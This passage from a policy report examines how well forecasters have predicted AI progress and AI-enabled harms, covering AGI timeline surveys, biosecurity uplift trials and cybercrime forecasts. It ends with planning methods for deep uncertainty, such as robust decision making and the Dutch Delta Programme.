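Benjamin Todd (2026) reviewed the forecasts of the previous 18 months in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, and AI experts somewhat less. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and developments they expected within six months mostly took six to 18. Todd says his own forecasts for the end of 2026 were also too low. However, his review covers a single period of fast progress, in which anyone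 who always predicts fast progress would score well.

*Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) reviews *What 2026 Looks Like*, an essay in which the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo described the coming years of AI. Kokotajlo correctly predicted that text predictors would become chatbots, which would learn to write notes to themselves as they reasoned and then become agents. His estimate of the amount of computing in the largest training run of 2024 was also close. Most of his political, geopolitical and cultural predictions failed. Asimov and Clarke were likewise better at predicting technology than politics and culture.

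### When forecasters expect AGI

The institute asked LEAP's panellists about AGI in spring 2026 and published the answers in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). It defined AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms the 90th percentile of professionals on at least 90% of the job's useful non-physical tasks. The system must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

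The median expert gave an 80% chance of this before 2100. If it happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance that it comes by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

The dates assume that AGI arrives this century, so the implied chance of AGI by 2050 is lower than 50%. Multiplying by the experts' probability that it does arrive this century gives about 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, with AGI becoming more likely than not in the late 2050s. By the end of the 2036 to 2046 planning period, the chance reaches roughly one in three. These figures are rough because they combine medians from separate answers, but the adjustment is large enough to affect a plan.

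The other widely cited source is a series of large surveys of AI researchers, most recently *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2024). Sarma and colleagues report that the median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047 in the 2023 survey, with ChatGPT released between the two. The table lists these dates with others that Sarma and colleagues collected.

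| Forecast | What has to happen | Middle date |
|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts, 2026 | Beats top-tenth professionals at non-physical work | 2050, if before 2100 |
| AI researchers, 2022 | Machines outperform people at every task | 2060 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | The same | 2047 |
| AI researchers, 2022 | Full automation of labour | 2164 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | The same | 2116 |
| Metaculus users, 2020 | The site's own, easier test | About 2070 |
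| Metaculus users, early 2026 | The same | About 2033 |

The 2047 median appears in a 2025 journal article, but the researchers gave their answers in 2023, before most of the progress described above. Sarma and colleagues also define the milestone in two ways. Their summary describes machines outperforming people at every task, while their methods chapter describes machines carrying out "most human professions at least as well as a typical human", an easier target taken from an older survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom.

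The researchers' median forecast moved by 13 years after a year of news, but it differs by 69 years depending on how the question is worded. The same group put the date when machines can do every task better than people in one century and the date when they can do every job in the next, though one might expect the second to follow soon after the first. Perhaps they were thinking about laws and customs when they read "labour". A planner who uses a date from such a survey also needs to consider the exact question that was asked.

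### What panellists will say and what will happen

LEAP's first survey described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress up to 2030. Murphy and colleagues originally reported that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance. Critics pointed out that the institute had asked what percentage of LEAP panellists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened, not how likely each scenario was.

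Suppose an expert thinks there is a 20% chance of rapid progress. If it happens, she expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid", and if it doesn't, she expects 10% to choose it anyway. Her best estimate of the average share is 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 10% = 26%, although the most likely share is 10% and she gives rapid progress itself a 20% chance. Some respondents may have given their estimate of the average share, and others the probability they assigned to rapid progress. At least one said afterwards that he had misread the question.

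The institute corrected the paper to say that the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will choose the rapid scenario. Its researchers defended the design. They argued that nobody can score a forecast of "rapid progress" unless someone decides in 2030 whether it happened, and they trust a panel to decide more than any one person. One added that several pieces of evidence supported each of the paper's main findings, and the critics stressed that the problem affected only one of the 18 questions. That seems fair, but the 23% is no longer much use as an estimate of how likely rapid progress is.

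The 2026 question about AGI has a milder version of the problem. It asks for the probability that more than half of the panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, so nobody has to guess a share. But a majority might agree only years after a system first meets the definition, or might be persuaded before then by a company's announcement. The definition also leaves out any system that is not on sale, such as one a government keeps for itself.

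### Where the dates come from

Sarma and colleagues review four of the methods behind these dates, which have different weaknesses. Surveys draw on people who know the field, but their answers change with the wording, and optimists may be more likely to enter the field. Forecasting sites and prediction markets react to news within hours. However, they need a precise test for settling the question, which tends to make the target easier and the date earlier. A market also ties up a bettor's money until the question resolves, so few people bet seriously on questions about 2045.

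A third method estimates how much computing power human-level AI would need, often by comparison with the brain, and when developers will be able to afford it. The researcher Ajeya Cotra used this method in 2020 and got a median estimate of about 2050. Analysts who update such models with newer trends get dates around 2030. Estimates of the brain's computing power differ by orders of magnitude, and modest changes to them can shift the forecast by decades.

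Extending measured trends is the simplest method, and in the 2022 tournament it was hard to beat. Over long periods, though, small differences in the estimated growth rate change the forecast greatly. METR's time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Ten more years at that rate would multiply it by about 145,000, while doubling every six months would multiply it by about a million. No one can measure the doubling time precisely enough to rule out either rate, and few people would expect the trend to last that long anyway.

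All four methods now give earlier dates than they did five years ago. Sarma and colleagues rate the direction of this change as a robust signal and the specific dates as a weak one. They may be a little generous about the direction because, as they acknowledge, survey respondents, market users and modellers read the same news and often each other's work. They also cite an older review of 95 predictions about AI, which found that experts' dates looked no different from those of non-experts or from past predictions that had failed.

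AI models may soon provide another method. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026), the writer Scott Alexander reports that specialised AI forecasters now equal or beat the best people on ordinary forecasting questions. Nobody yet knows how well this carries over to conditional questions. The Forecasting Research Institute already uses a group of models to track the odds of catastrophe on a public dashboard, which it describes in *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026). An AI forecast about 2045 will take as long to score as a human one.

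### Three disagreements behind the dates

In a review finished in early 2026, Sarma and colleagues trace much of the remaining spread to three disputes. Some new evidence has since appeared on each.

Some people expect larger versions of present systems, with modest improvements, to reach AGI. Others expect a plateau or think that present systems lack something essential. The computer scientist Yann LeCun, for example, argues that models which predict text have no real model of the world and cannot plan. Some sceptics also doubt that such systems could make the conceptual leaps needed to invent their own successors.

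Sarma and colleagues suggested watching whether improvements carry over to new kinds of problem, and in mathematics they clearly have. No model could have memorised the Navier–Stokes solution, so it is hard to reconcile with the view that current AI only recombines what it has read. Progress also did not plateau in 2026. Todd finds that four sources of progress still work: larger initial training, reinforcement learning, more computing time per answer, and software that lets models act as agents. But three of these go beyond making a model bigger, so the narrowest claim about scaling, which concerns model size alone, remains untested. In Epoch AI's trials, the best models still fell short of its own staff's standard in November, which is consistent with the view that something is missing. The case for a plateau has weakened a lot, more than the case that AGI needs a further idea.

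**How fast use spreads.** Some experts expect capable AI to overcome the usual obstacles to adoption by itself, while others expect law, liability, habit and slow-moving organisations to delay its effects for decades. The studies that Sarma and colleagues cite for slow effects are already old. One tracked Danish workers to early 2024. Another, by METR, found that experienced programmers worked 19% more slowly with the AI tools of early 2025, although they believed they had worked 20% faster. The agents of late 2026 can operate ordinary office software through the screen, which removes one obstacle. Their uneven quality is still an obstacle, because employers have to check work that is sometimes unreliable.

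This dispute is probably the least settled of the three, and it matters least for misuse, since an attack doesn't depend on wide adoption.

If AI systems take over most AI research, they could improve their successors quickly. Some experts expect years of progress within months, possibly inside a company and out of public view. Others expect a steadier rise in public view, and a third group thinks that shortages of chips, data or ideas will keep progress slow for a decade or more.

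The best public evidence here is indirect. In February 2026 OpenAI described its model GPT-5.3-Codex as "instrumental in creating itself", but companies have reasons to emphasize AI's role in their work, and the records needed to measure how much research AI does are private. More automation also won't necessarily speed up progress, because keeping the present pace may take ever more research effort.

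Sarma and colleagues estimated that AI agents would manage week-long projects by the late 2020s if METR's time horizon followed its long-run trend, or as early as late 2026 if the recent acceleration continued. It is now late 2026, but it is hard to check whether agents have reached that point, because METR's current tasks give unreliable estimates above 16 hours and a working week is about 40.

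## Can anyone forecast the harm a new AI capability will do?

Nobody has yet shown that they can reliably forecast the harm a new AI capability will do. Two well-documented attempts in biology erred in opposite directions. Experts expected AI to match top virologists on a difficult test after 2030, but a model had done so by April 2025. Later that year, other forecasters expected AI to help beginners in a laboratory far more than it did.

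### The steps between a capability and a harm

An AI model that could help with an attack does harm only if someone who wants to cause that kind of harm has access to it, with its safeguards absent or broken. That person also needs enough practical skill to act on the model's advice, as well as materials and equipment. The attack must then get past any defences, from police work to vaccines. The chance of harm is the chance that the first of these conditions is met, multiplied by the chance that each later one is met given that the earlier ones have been.

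Errors in the estimates also multiply. The table compares the true chances for a hypothetical extremist group over one year with the estimates of two forecasters, one who halves every chance and one who doubles it.

| Step | Low forecaster | True chance | High forecaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gets a capable model | 25% | 50% | 100% |
| Decides to use it for an attack | 10% | 20% | 40% |
| Has enough practical skill | 5% | 10% | 20% |
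| Obtains the materials | 15% | 30% | 60% |
| Gets past the defences | 15% | 30% | 60% |
| All five | 0.003% | 0.09% | 2.9% |

The two forecasters' final answers differ by a factor of about a thousand, though each forecaster is wrong by only a factor of two at any step. If errors of that size were too high or too low at random, they would partly cancel, and the final answer would typically be wrong by a factor of about five. But the errors are often in the same direction, because someone who expects fast AI progress will probably raise several of the estimates at once.

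Forecasters also disagree widely. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people how likely humans were to cause a disease outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. A quarter of them put the probability at 0.005% or less and another quarter put it at 1% or more, according to *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* by Parry, Williams and colleagues.

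If AI removes some of the steps in an attack, it can also change who is most likely to carry one out. Sandberg and Nelson (2020), in *Who Should We Fear More*, modelled biological risk as a chain of steps that a few powerful actors and many weak ones try to complete. A powerful actor is the most likely culprit when there are many steps, but weak actors can quickly overtake as the number falls. Suppose there are 1,000 weak groups for every powerful one, and that a powerful group has an 80% chance of completing each step and a weak group 20%. With six steps, the powerful group would produce about four times as many successes as all the weak groups together, but with four steps the weak groups would produce about four times as many as the powerful one.

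### A test that AI passed years early

Forecasters have tried to estimate the whole chain from AI capability to harm at once. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025), 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled generalists estimated the chance that humans would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert said 0.3%. The institute then asked how that would change if AI had reached various capabilities by early 2026. If AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which measures the ability to solve problems with laboratory experiments, the median expert put the risk at 1.5%.

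Most participants thought AI would first match a group of top virologists after 2030. But when the institute and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio checked, they found that OpenAI's o3 model had already done so in April 2025. According to METR (2026), o3 also beat 94% of virology experts on questions in their own specialities.

The 77 people surveyed later in 2025 again gave a median yearly risk of 0.3%, rather than 1.5%, even though AI had by then met the condition. Their question also covered slightly more events, because $1 trillion in damage was enough to count. They were different people, and some may not have known about the result. They may also have found the capability less alarming once it existed and no epidemic had followed. A government that had used the test as a warning sign would have seen the condition met at least five years early, and then heard from the new forecasters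 that the risk was unchanged.

The experts' 1.5% may also reflect more than the effect of the capability itself. An expert told to assume that AI will match top virologists by 2026 would also infer that AI is progressing much faster than they had thought, and may raise their risk estimate partly for that reason.

The same experts thought safeguards would help a lot. If AI enabled half of non-experts to make a live influenza virus, their median forecast was 1.25%. It fell to 0.4% if AI companies also made their safeguards hard to bypass and the law required DNA makers to screen orders. These are estimates, and nobody has measured the safeguards' effect.

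### The laboratory trial

The practical-skill step in the chain is easier to test. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial that the non-profit Active Site ran in the summer of 2025. In the trial, 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to attempt tasks that together model the work of reconstructing a virus. The organisers randomly assigned 77 of them to use leading AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Nobody taught the participants the techniques, and the staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI. The AI models had no safety classifiers, the filters that companies use to block dangerous requests.

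Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). That difference could easily be due to chance. The forecasters had expected much higher completion rates, especially with AI.

| Median forecast or result | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
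| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists did worst, perhaps because experts forget how hard their work is for a beginner. Parry and colleagues warn that the groups of forecasters were small and that this is only one result.

The trial is weaker evidence about uplift than the 5.2% suggests. With so few people finishing, it had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success. Combining data from all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI multiplied the chance of finishing the core tasks by about 1.3, with a 95% range of 0.7 to 2.35. The forecasters' medians of 12% and 27% imply a multiple of 2.25, just inside that range. So the forecasters were clearly wrong about how many beginners would succeed, but they may have been less wrong about how much AI would help. The virologists' figures imply a multiple of 1.33, almost exactly what Hong and colleagues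 estimated.

People with AI also got further through the work. More of them completed 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, and 69% of them succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the group without AI. But over the eight weeks they became somewhat less confident in AI, while the other group became more convinced that it would have helped. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single AI model.

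After seeing the trial's results, 26 of the 65 forecasters who answered a second survey lowered their estimate of outbreak risk in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The forecasters also estimated the risk if a repeat of the trial had gone differently. Their median was 0.3% if 5% of the people with AI succeeded, 0.7% if 25% did and 1.3% if 50% did. These points lie close to a straight line, which would reach about 0.2% if no beginner succeeded. The forecasters therefore seem to have thought that most of the present risk comes from sources other than beginners with AI. These sources include accidents such as laboratory leaks, since the question covered any outbreak that people cause. They also include skilled attackers, and the trial did not test how much AI helps them.

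### Whether newer models would help more

Zhang (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found that on computer-based tasks, beginners with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. The AI models often did even better alone, so the beginners were not making full use of them. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review that compares this result with the laboratory trial, suggests that people with some university biology may benefit more than complete beginners, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers.

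One explanation for the gap is tacit knowledge, the know-how that people get only from practice. A video can show what healthy cells look like better than text can, which may be why participants liked YouTube. But Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, read the participants' conversations with AI and their laboratory notebooks and found that planning was also a problem. One core task began with planning that could be done entirely on a computer. The original analysis credited 56 people with getting an important part of it right, but only 29 ended up with a plan that could have worked. Of those 29, 12 (41%) succeeded in the laboratory. Bad advice from the models contributed to the failures, and Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the same mistakes.

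Sixty of the 77 people with AI got as far as requesting materials. If all sixty had had a workable plan and 41% had then succeeded, about 25 people would have completed the task instead of 12, even if nobody's laboratory skills had improved. This estimate is probably too optimistic, since people who planned well may also have been better in the laboratory.

Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* that the simplest routes to misuse need only basic laboratory skills, and that biosecurity professionals therefore rely too much on attackers' inexperience. The trial gives this argument mixed support, because most beginners grew cells but very few completed all three core tasks in eight weeks.

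Before Rodriguez and colleagues published their analysis, the forecasters predicted that 7% of people with AI would succeed in a repeat of the trial with 2026 models, and 11% with 2030 models. They had predicted 27% for the first trial, so they may have overcorrected. A repeat would help to settle this. The AI company Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial in which beginners planned how to reconstruct a virus, with help from either Beam or a rival model. The difference between the two groups was not statistically significant, and nobody tested the plans in a laboratory. Reflection's laboratory trials are at an early stage.

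Testing has trouble keeping up with the models. Active Site's participants finished in August 2025, the results came out in February 2026, and the reanalysis appeared in November. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* recommends a new trial every six months and warns that nobody knows whether trials like this overestimate or underestimate the effect outside the laboratory. Active Site supplied the materials and a working laboratory, which a real attacker would have to find, but an attacker could also take longer than eight weeks and ask other people for help.

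### From one year to ten

The forecasts of epidemic risk covered only 2028, but a planner may want to know the risk over ten or twenty years. The table gives the chance of at least one such epidemic if the yearly chance stays the same.

| Yearly chance | Over ten years | Over twenty years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3% (experts' baseline) | 3.0% | 5.8% |
| 0.4% (with safeguards) | 3.9% | 7.7% |
| 1.5% (AI matches top virologists) | 14.0% | 26.1% |

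A small disagreement about the annual risk becomes a large one over a decade. A government might reasonably treat a 3% chance of 100,000 deaths as one danger among many, but a 14% chance is hard to ignore.

The yearly chance probably won't stay the same, though. Models will improve, and more of them will have published parameters. Laboratories may also need less human skill. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) describes a laboratory in Shanghai where AI agents turn ordinary written requests into DNA experiments. People still set it up, prepared its supplies and dealt with some equipment failures, and its developers did not show that a beginner could use it for anything dangerous. But a forecast for 2040 that assumes today's need for practical skill could be badly wrong. Better safeguards, faster detection of disease and new vaccines could instead lower the risk.

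If the yearly chance rose steadily from 0.3% to 1.5% over ten years, the total chance would be just under 9%. If it fell from 1.5% to 0.3% instead, the total would be the same, but most of the danger would come early. A laboratory network that opened in the eighth year would be too late for more than half of the risk in the first case, and for much more of it in the second.

### LEAP's forecasts of a major harm

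The Forecasting Research Institute's monthly expert panel, LEAP, considered a wider range of harms in May and June 2026. In the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gives a 62% chance that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. Superforecasters say 70% and the public 35%. If such an event does happen, experts and superforecasters see a 25% chance that it comes by 2031 and a 50% chance that it comes by 2035.

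Multiplying the experts' two answers gives about a 31% chance by the end of 2035. That works out at roughly 4% a year from the date of the survey. Going from 31% to 62% over the next fifteen years also takes about 4% a year, so the implied risk is nearly flat. (The 2031 answer makes it a little less even, with about 3% a year until then and 5% in the following four years.)

A flat risk does not fit very well with the panel's views on AI progress. The median expert expects AI to keep improving for decades, and puts the chance that AI causes a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity by 2050 at 5% if progress is rapid and 1% if it is slow. The yearly chance of a smaller disaster would presumably also rise as AI becomes more capable and runs more of the world's infrastructure.

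Perhaps the experts expect defences to improve at about the same pace. The flat line may also partly reflect their uncertainty. If they give equal odds to a dangerous world with an 8% risk each year and a safer one with 1%, the average risk starts at 4.5%. After ten years without a disaster, the safer world looks more likely, and the average falls to about 3.3% even though neither world has changed. For the average to stay flat, the risk in at least one of the worlds has to rise. Or the experts may never have thought about yearly risk, and the flat line may come from combining the medians of separate questions. In any case, 4% a year is not a safe assumption for the 2040s.

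These figures also cover much more than misuse. Forecasters most often expected the event to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduced into critical infrastructure. Military systems came next. Transport accidents and the deliberate use of AI as a weapon were less common answers. A single accident with a driverless bus could kill 50 people. The panel did not say how much of the 62% comes from misuse, so a government cannot use the figure to decide how much to spend on preventing misuse.

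### What older lists of threats got right

Some earlier forecasts named particular kinds of misuse without giving probabilities. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) looked about five years ahead. It warned that AI would make existing attacks cheaper and more common, allow new kinds of attack, and make attacks better targeted and harder to trace.

The misuse that Bengio and colleagues document suggests that the forecast was broadly right about digital crime, although some of what it predicted took longer than five years to happen. But it was easy to predict that existing attacks would become cheaper, since people were already committing these crimes. The warnings about new kinds of attack were so vague that almost any new method would fit them.

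Researchers at University College London ran a workshop that looked up to fifteen years ahead and ranked about 20 AI-enabled crimes by how worrying they were, and published the results in 2020. Greatrix's *AI enabled future crime* reports that fake audio and video ranked first, including calls in which a criminal pretends to be someone's child and asks for money. The other crimes of most concern were tailored phishing (deceptive messages written for a particular victim), large-scale blackmail, fake news, attacks on systems that AI controls, and the use of driverless vehicles as weapons.

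Impersonation seems to deserve first place, and phishing and blackmail belong near the top too. Driverless vehicles have not become a common weapon, but the ranking covers about eight more years, so it is too early to call their high ranking a mistake. The workshop's participants tended to give lower ratings to crimes against individuals that could not be committed on a large scale, such as AI-assisted stalking. That reasoning may have led them to underrate sexual imagery made without consent, which is not among the top six crimes. Each image harms a particular person, but AI lets offenders make large numbers of them.

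Official forecasts of cyberattacks have covered shorter periods. In January 2024 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said AI would "almost certainly" increase the volume and impact of attacks over the next two years. The NCSC's later assessment, *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, draws on classified intelligence and public sources. ITPro's *AI-enabled cyber attacks exacerbated by digital divide in UK* reports that the assessment describes a further increase as highly likely, mainly because attackers will get better at what they already do. These forecasts would be correct if attacks increased by any amount, so they give a company reason to improve its defences but do not help it decide how much to spend.

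Crime figures are consistent with these warnings. The FBI recorded nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime in 2025, up from $10.3 billion in 2022. But these figures cannot show how much of the increase is due to AI, because the total does not separate crimes that used AI from the rest, and losses might have grown without AI.

LEAP's experts also forecast the losses that victims will report to the FBI. With slow AI progress, their median for 2026 is $25 billion, rising to $35 billion two years later and to $46 billion by 2031. With rapid progress, the figures for the same three years are $31 billion, $50 billion and $70 billion. Losses doubled between 2022 and 2025. If they keep doubling every three years, they will reach about $26 billion in 2026 and $42 billion in 2028, which is between the two forecasts, and about $84 billion in 2031, which is above both. So even with rapid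 AI progress, the experts expect growth in losses to slow after 2028. They may be right, but extending the trend was hard to beat in the institute's 2022 tournament. The FBI's total for 2026 will be the first check on the forecasts, but the total for 2031 will be the clearest test of whether growth slows.

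## How can governments plan when they cannot trust the forecast?

Governments can plan without a reliable forecast by choosing measures that do acceptably well in many different futures and agreeing beforehand on what would make them change course. American defence planners, financial supervisors and Dutch water managers already do some of this, as Mengesha, Collins and colleagues point out in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026). This approach still requires probabilities, but fewer, and rough ones are often good enough.

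### Ranking risks or testing measures

Governments usually list the risks they face, judge how likely and how harmful each one is, and prepare for those that rank highest. This method works for house fires and winter storms because long records show how often they happen. It also helps officials justify spending more on one danger than another.

How officials rank the risks of AI misuse may depend mostly on whom they ask. Forecasts of the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 ran from 0.005% or less in the lowest quarter of answers to 1% or more in the highest. If the outbreak did $1 trillion of damage, the expected loss for that year would be at most $50 million on the low forecasts and at least $10 billion on the high ones. The FBI's total for cybercrime losses in 2025 was nearly $21 billion, so the expected loss from an outbreak looks negligible beside it on the low forecasts and comparable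 on the high ones.

Governments can also rank the right kind of threat highest and still make the wrong preparations. An influenza pandemic topped the UK's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but Mengesha and colleagues note that the plans did not allow for people without symptoms spreading a disease, as happened with COVID-19. *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* (Marchau, Walker and colleagues, 2019) describes a similar gap in forecasts for the Channel Tunnel, where most studies of future passenger numbers ignored competition from cheap airlines and the price changes ferries would make in response to the tunnel. Twenty years after it opened, the tunnel still carried fewer people than the studies had predicted.

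In the same book, Robert Lempert of RAND calls the usual method "agree-on-assumptions", because people must agree on how likely each future is before they can compare policies. Anyone who dislikes a policy can then attack the forecast behind it, even if the policy would also make sense under other forecasts. In his alternative, "agree-on-decisions", analysts start with the policies, find the futures in which each one fails, and only then ask how likely those futures are.

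### An example with three futures

A hypothetical government faces two possible attacks, A and B. It can wait, build a general capacity to respond to attacks, or build a defence that works only against A. The table shows its total loss in each future, including what it spends on the measure.

| Choice | No attack | Attack A | Attack B | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 100 | 100 | 85 |
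| General response capacity | 10 | 50 | 50 | 35 |
| Defence against A alone | 10 | 15 | 110 | 60 |

Regret is how much worse a choice turns out than the best choice for the future that happens. If attack A comes, the defence against A is best, with a loss of 15, so waiting has a regret of 85 and general capacity a regret of 35. If attack B comes, general capacity is best, and the regret is 50 for waiting and 60 for the defence against A. If no attack comes, waiting is best, and either measure has a regret of 10. A government that wants to minimise its largest regret will choose general capacity, whose largest regret is 35, though it is the best choice in only one of the three futures.

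Other rules for choosing without probabilities often give the same answer. General capacity has the smallest worst-case loss (50, compared with 100 and 110). It also has the lowest average loss if all three futures count equally (about 37, compared with 45 for the defence against A and 67 for waiting). But an optimist would wait if they gave the best case more than 83% of the weight and the worst case the rest. Lempert writes that no such rule is best in all circumstances, and that choosing one is part of the decision.

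A forecast can change which measure is better. Compared with general capacity, the defence against A reduces the loss by 35 if A happens and increases it by 60 if B happens. Its expected loss is lower only if A is more than 60/35, or about 1.7, times as likely as B. The chance of no attack makes no difference, because both measures cost 10 in that case. So the government doesn't need to know whether the chance of attack A is 2% or 20%. If its advisers disagree about almost everything else but all think A is at least three times as likely as B, it has enough information to choose the defence against A over general capacity.

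Minimising the largest regret is a poor way to decide whether to act at all, because it ranks general capacity above waiting even if the chance of any attack is one in a million. Waiting has a lower expected loss than general capacity whenever the combined chance of A and B is below one in six, or about 17%. Long-range forecasters could probably help if the true figure were 1% or 60%, but their record gives little reason to trust them to tell 12% from 22%.

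Preparation costs also add up. If the government spent 10 on each of ten unrelated threats, it would lose 100 even if nothing happened, which is as much as it would lose from one attack with no preparation. A measure that would help in a catastrophe is therefore not necessarily robust.

### Robust decision making

Robust decision making applies the same reasoning to hundreds or thousands of futures. Researchers at RAND developed it in the 1990s, after arguments over how to use computer models of war and society that nobody could properly validate. Lempert describes the method in five steps and illustrates them with an early study of climate policy.

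The people involved first set out their goals, the policies they could adopt, the main uncertainties, and a model that connects them. The climate study compared four policies: doing nothing, taxing carbon, subsidising low-carbon technology, and combining the tax with the subsidy.

Next, analysts run every policy through the model under many different sets of assumptions. The climate model had 30 uncertain inputs, such as the future cost of solar power and how quickly businesses hear about new technology from each other. The researchers selected 1,611 combinations of inputs that all reproduced the economic history of 1950 to 2000. Even so, the emissions projected from these combinations for the middle of this century differed by up to a factor of ten.

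In the third step, analysts use a computer to search the results for simple descriptions of the futures in which a policy misses its goals, such as "the technology stays expensive and news of it spreads slowly". These descriptions become the scenarios that people discuss.

The fourth step is to compare what each policy gains and gives up in those scenarios. Analysts bring in likelihoods here, by working out how probable a bad scenario would have to be before a different policy became the better choice. The figure of 1.7 in the small example came from this kind of calculation. Finally, they use the results to design better policies, often with signposts and follow-up measures, and test those too. In the climate study, the combination of tax and subsidy was robust both by its largest regret and by the range of futures in which it did well.

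Doing the same for AI misuse would be hard, because no model of AI-enabled attacks has fifty years of data to reproduce. Lempert answers that a model can help find a policy's weak points without predicting anything. That is fair, but running a model a thousand times won't reveal a way of attacking that it leaves out.

An older RAND method, assumption-based planning, needs no computer. Planners search a written plan for load-bearing assumptions, those that would make the plan fail if they were wrong, and ask which of them could fail during the plan's lifetime. For example, a plan to prevent misuse through safeguards on commercial models assumes that open-weight models will stay less capable. A government could try to keep that assumption true, prepare for it to fail, and watch for signs that it is failing. Lempert calls these shaping actions, hedging actions and signposts.

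### Adaptive pathways

Planners also have to decide the order and timing of their measures. Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues (2013) set out a method for this in *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways*. It is based on adaptation tipping points, the points at which measures stop being good enough. The date a measure reaches its tipping point is its "sell-by date", which differs between scenarios. For example, a dike that is high enough until 2100 if the sea rises slowly may be too low by 2060 if it rises fast.

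Planners first define success in numbers and check where present policy would fall short in each scenario. They then list possible measures, estimate how long each would last, and discard the ineffective ones. They draw the remaining measures as lines on a diagram like a metro map. Each line ends where the measure stops being adequate, and interchanges show which measures could follow. The planners pick a few preferred routes, add signposts and corrective measures, and write a plan that separates what to do now from what can wait. They then carry out the first measures and watch the signposts.

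Haasnoot and colleagues tried this on the IJsselmeer, a lake that supplies large parts of the Netherlands with fresh water in dry periods. They defined success as a hundred years with no floods, no harm to nature, and a water shortage no more than about once a decade. In their scenarios, the sea rose by 35 to 85 centimetres by 2100, and the population either fell from 16 million to 12 million or grew to 24 million. The table shows some of the measures for water supply.

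| Measure | Good enough until | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|
| Improve present policy with flexible lake levels | 2030–2040 | None |
| Raise the lake by 0.1 m | 2050–2060 | None |
| Use water more efficiently in the regions | 2050–2070 | Low |
| Raise the lake by 0.6 m in spring | 2070–2090 | Low |
| Raise the lake by 1.1 m in spring | After 2100 | Moderate |
| Switch to crops that tolerate salt or drought | After 2100 | Moderate |

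The large rise in the lake's level would solve the problem for the whole century, but nobody would need it before about 2080. Haasnoot and colleagues therefore proposed starting with flexible lake levels and more efficient water use. Planning rules would control building nearby to keep the option of a higher lake open. People who favoured government control, environmental protection or free markets would prefer different later steps, but the same first steps suited all of them.

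The case was a simplified illustration, and its dates came partly from expert judgement. Newer model results suggested that present policy might last about 50 years rather than 30. Haasnoot and colleagues argue that the dates only have to be roughly right. This is reasonable for a measure that takes two years, but less so for one that takes twenty.

Most measures also take time to put in place, so governments have to decide well before the sell-by date. Suppose a country's existing laboratories will be able to cope with new diseases until some time between 2036 and 2044, and a better network takes eight years to build. To be safe, the government has to decide by 2028. But if it does the slow early work now, such as passing the necessary laws and training specialists, it might cut the remaining time to three years and be able to wait until 2033. Like the planning rules around the lake, this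 early work would keep an option open without the government paying for all of it.

### The Dutch experience

The Dutch government uses a version of this method in its Delta Programme, which covers flood protection and freshwater supply. A chapter in the book by Marchau and colleagues describes how it works. Several people who helped run the programme co-wrote the chapter, so their favourable view of it needs some caution.

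The Netherlands built its Delta Works after a flood in 1953, but it began its newer flood-protection programme without a disaster. In 2008 an official committee advised that the danger was not acute but that preparations were urgent. Parliament then passed a law creating a fund of about €1 billion a year for twenty years and a commissioner who works at some distance from daily politics. A short-lived government later tried to dismantle the arrangement and failed because the law protected it. Twenty-year plans for AI misuse would need similar protection because they would have to survive several changes of government.

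Some of the programme's measures are easy to adjust. Engineers protect the coast by adding sand offshore, and they can change the amount each year as the sea rises. Other measures keep an option open. Engineers built a river bypass near Nijmegen before the climate required it, because housing might otherwise have covered the land.

The programme reviews its main decisions every six years and its flood standards every twelve. Since 2017 a Signal Group of outside experts has also looked for developments that might justify a change of plan. Its members agreed beforehand that a development would count only if someone had measured it, it had a physical explanation, and it was likely to matter soon. In its first year the group discussed 20 developments, and two met the test: faster deterioration of the Antarctic ice, and heavier and more frequent cloudbursts.

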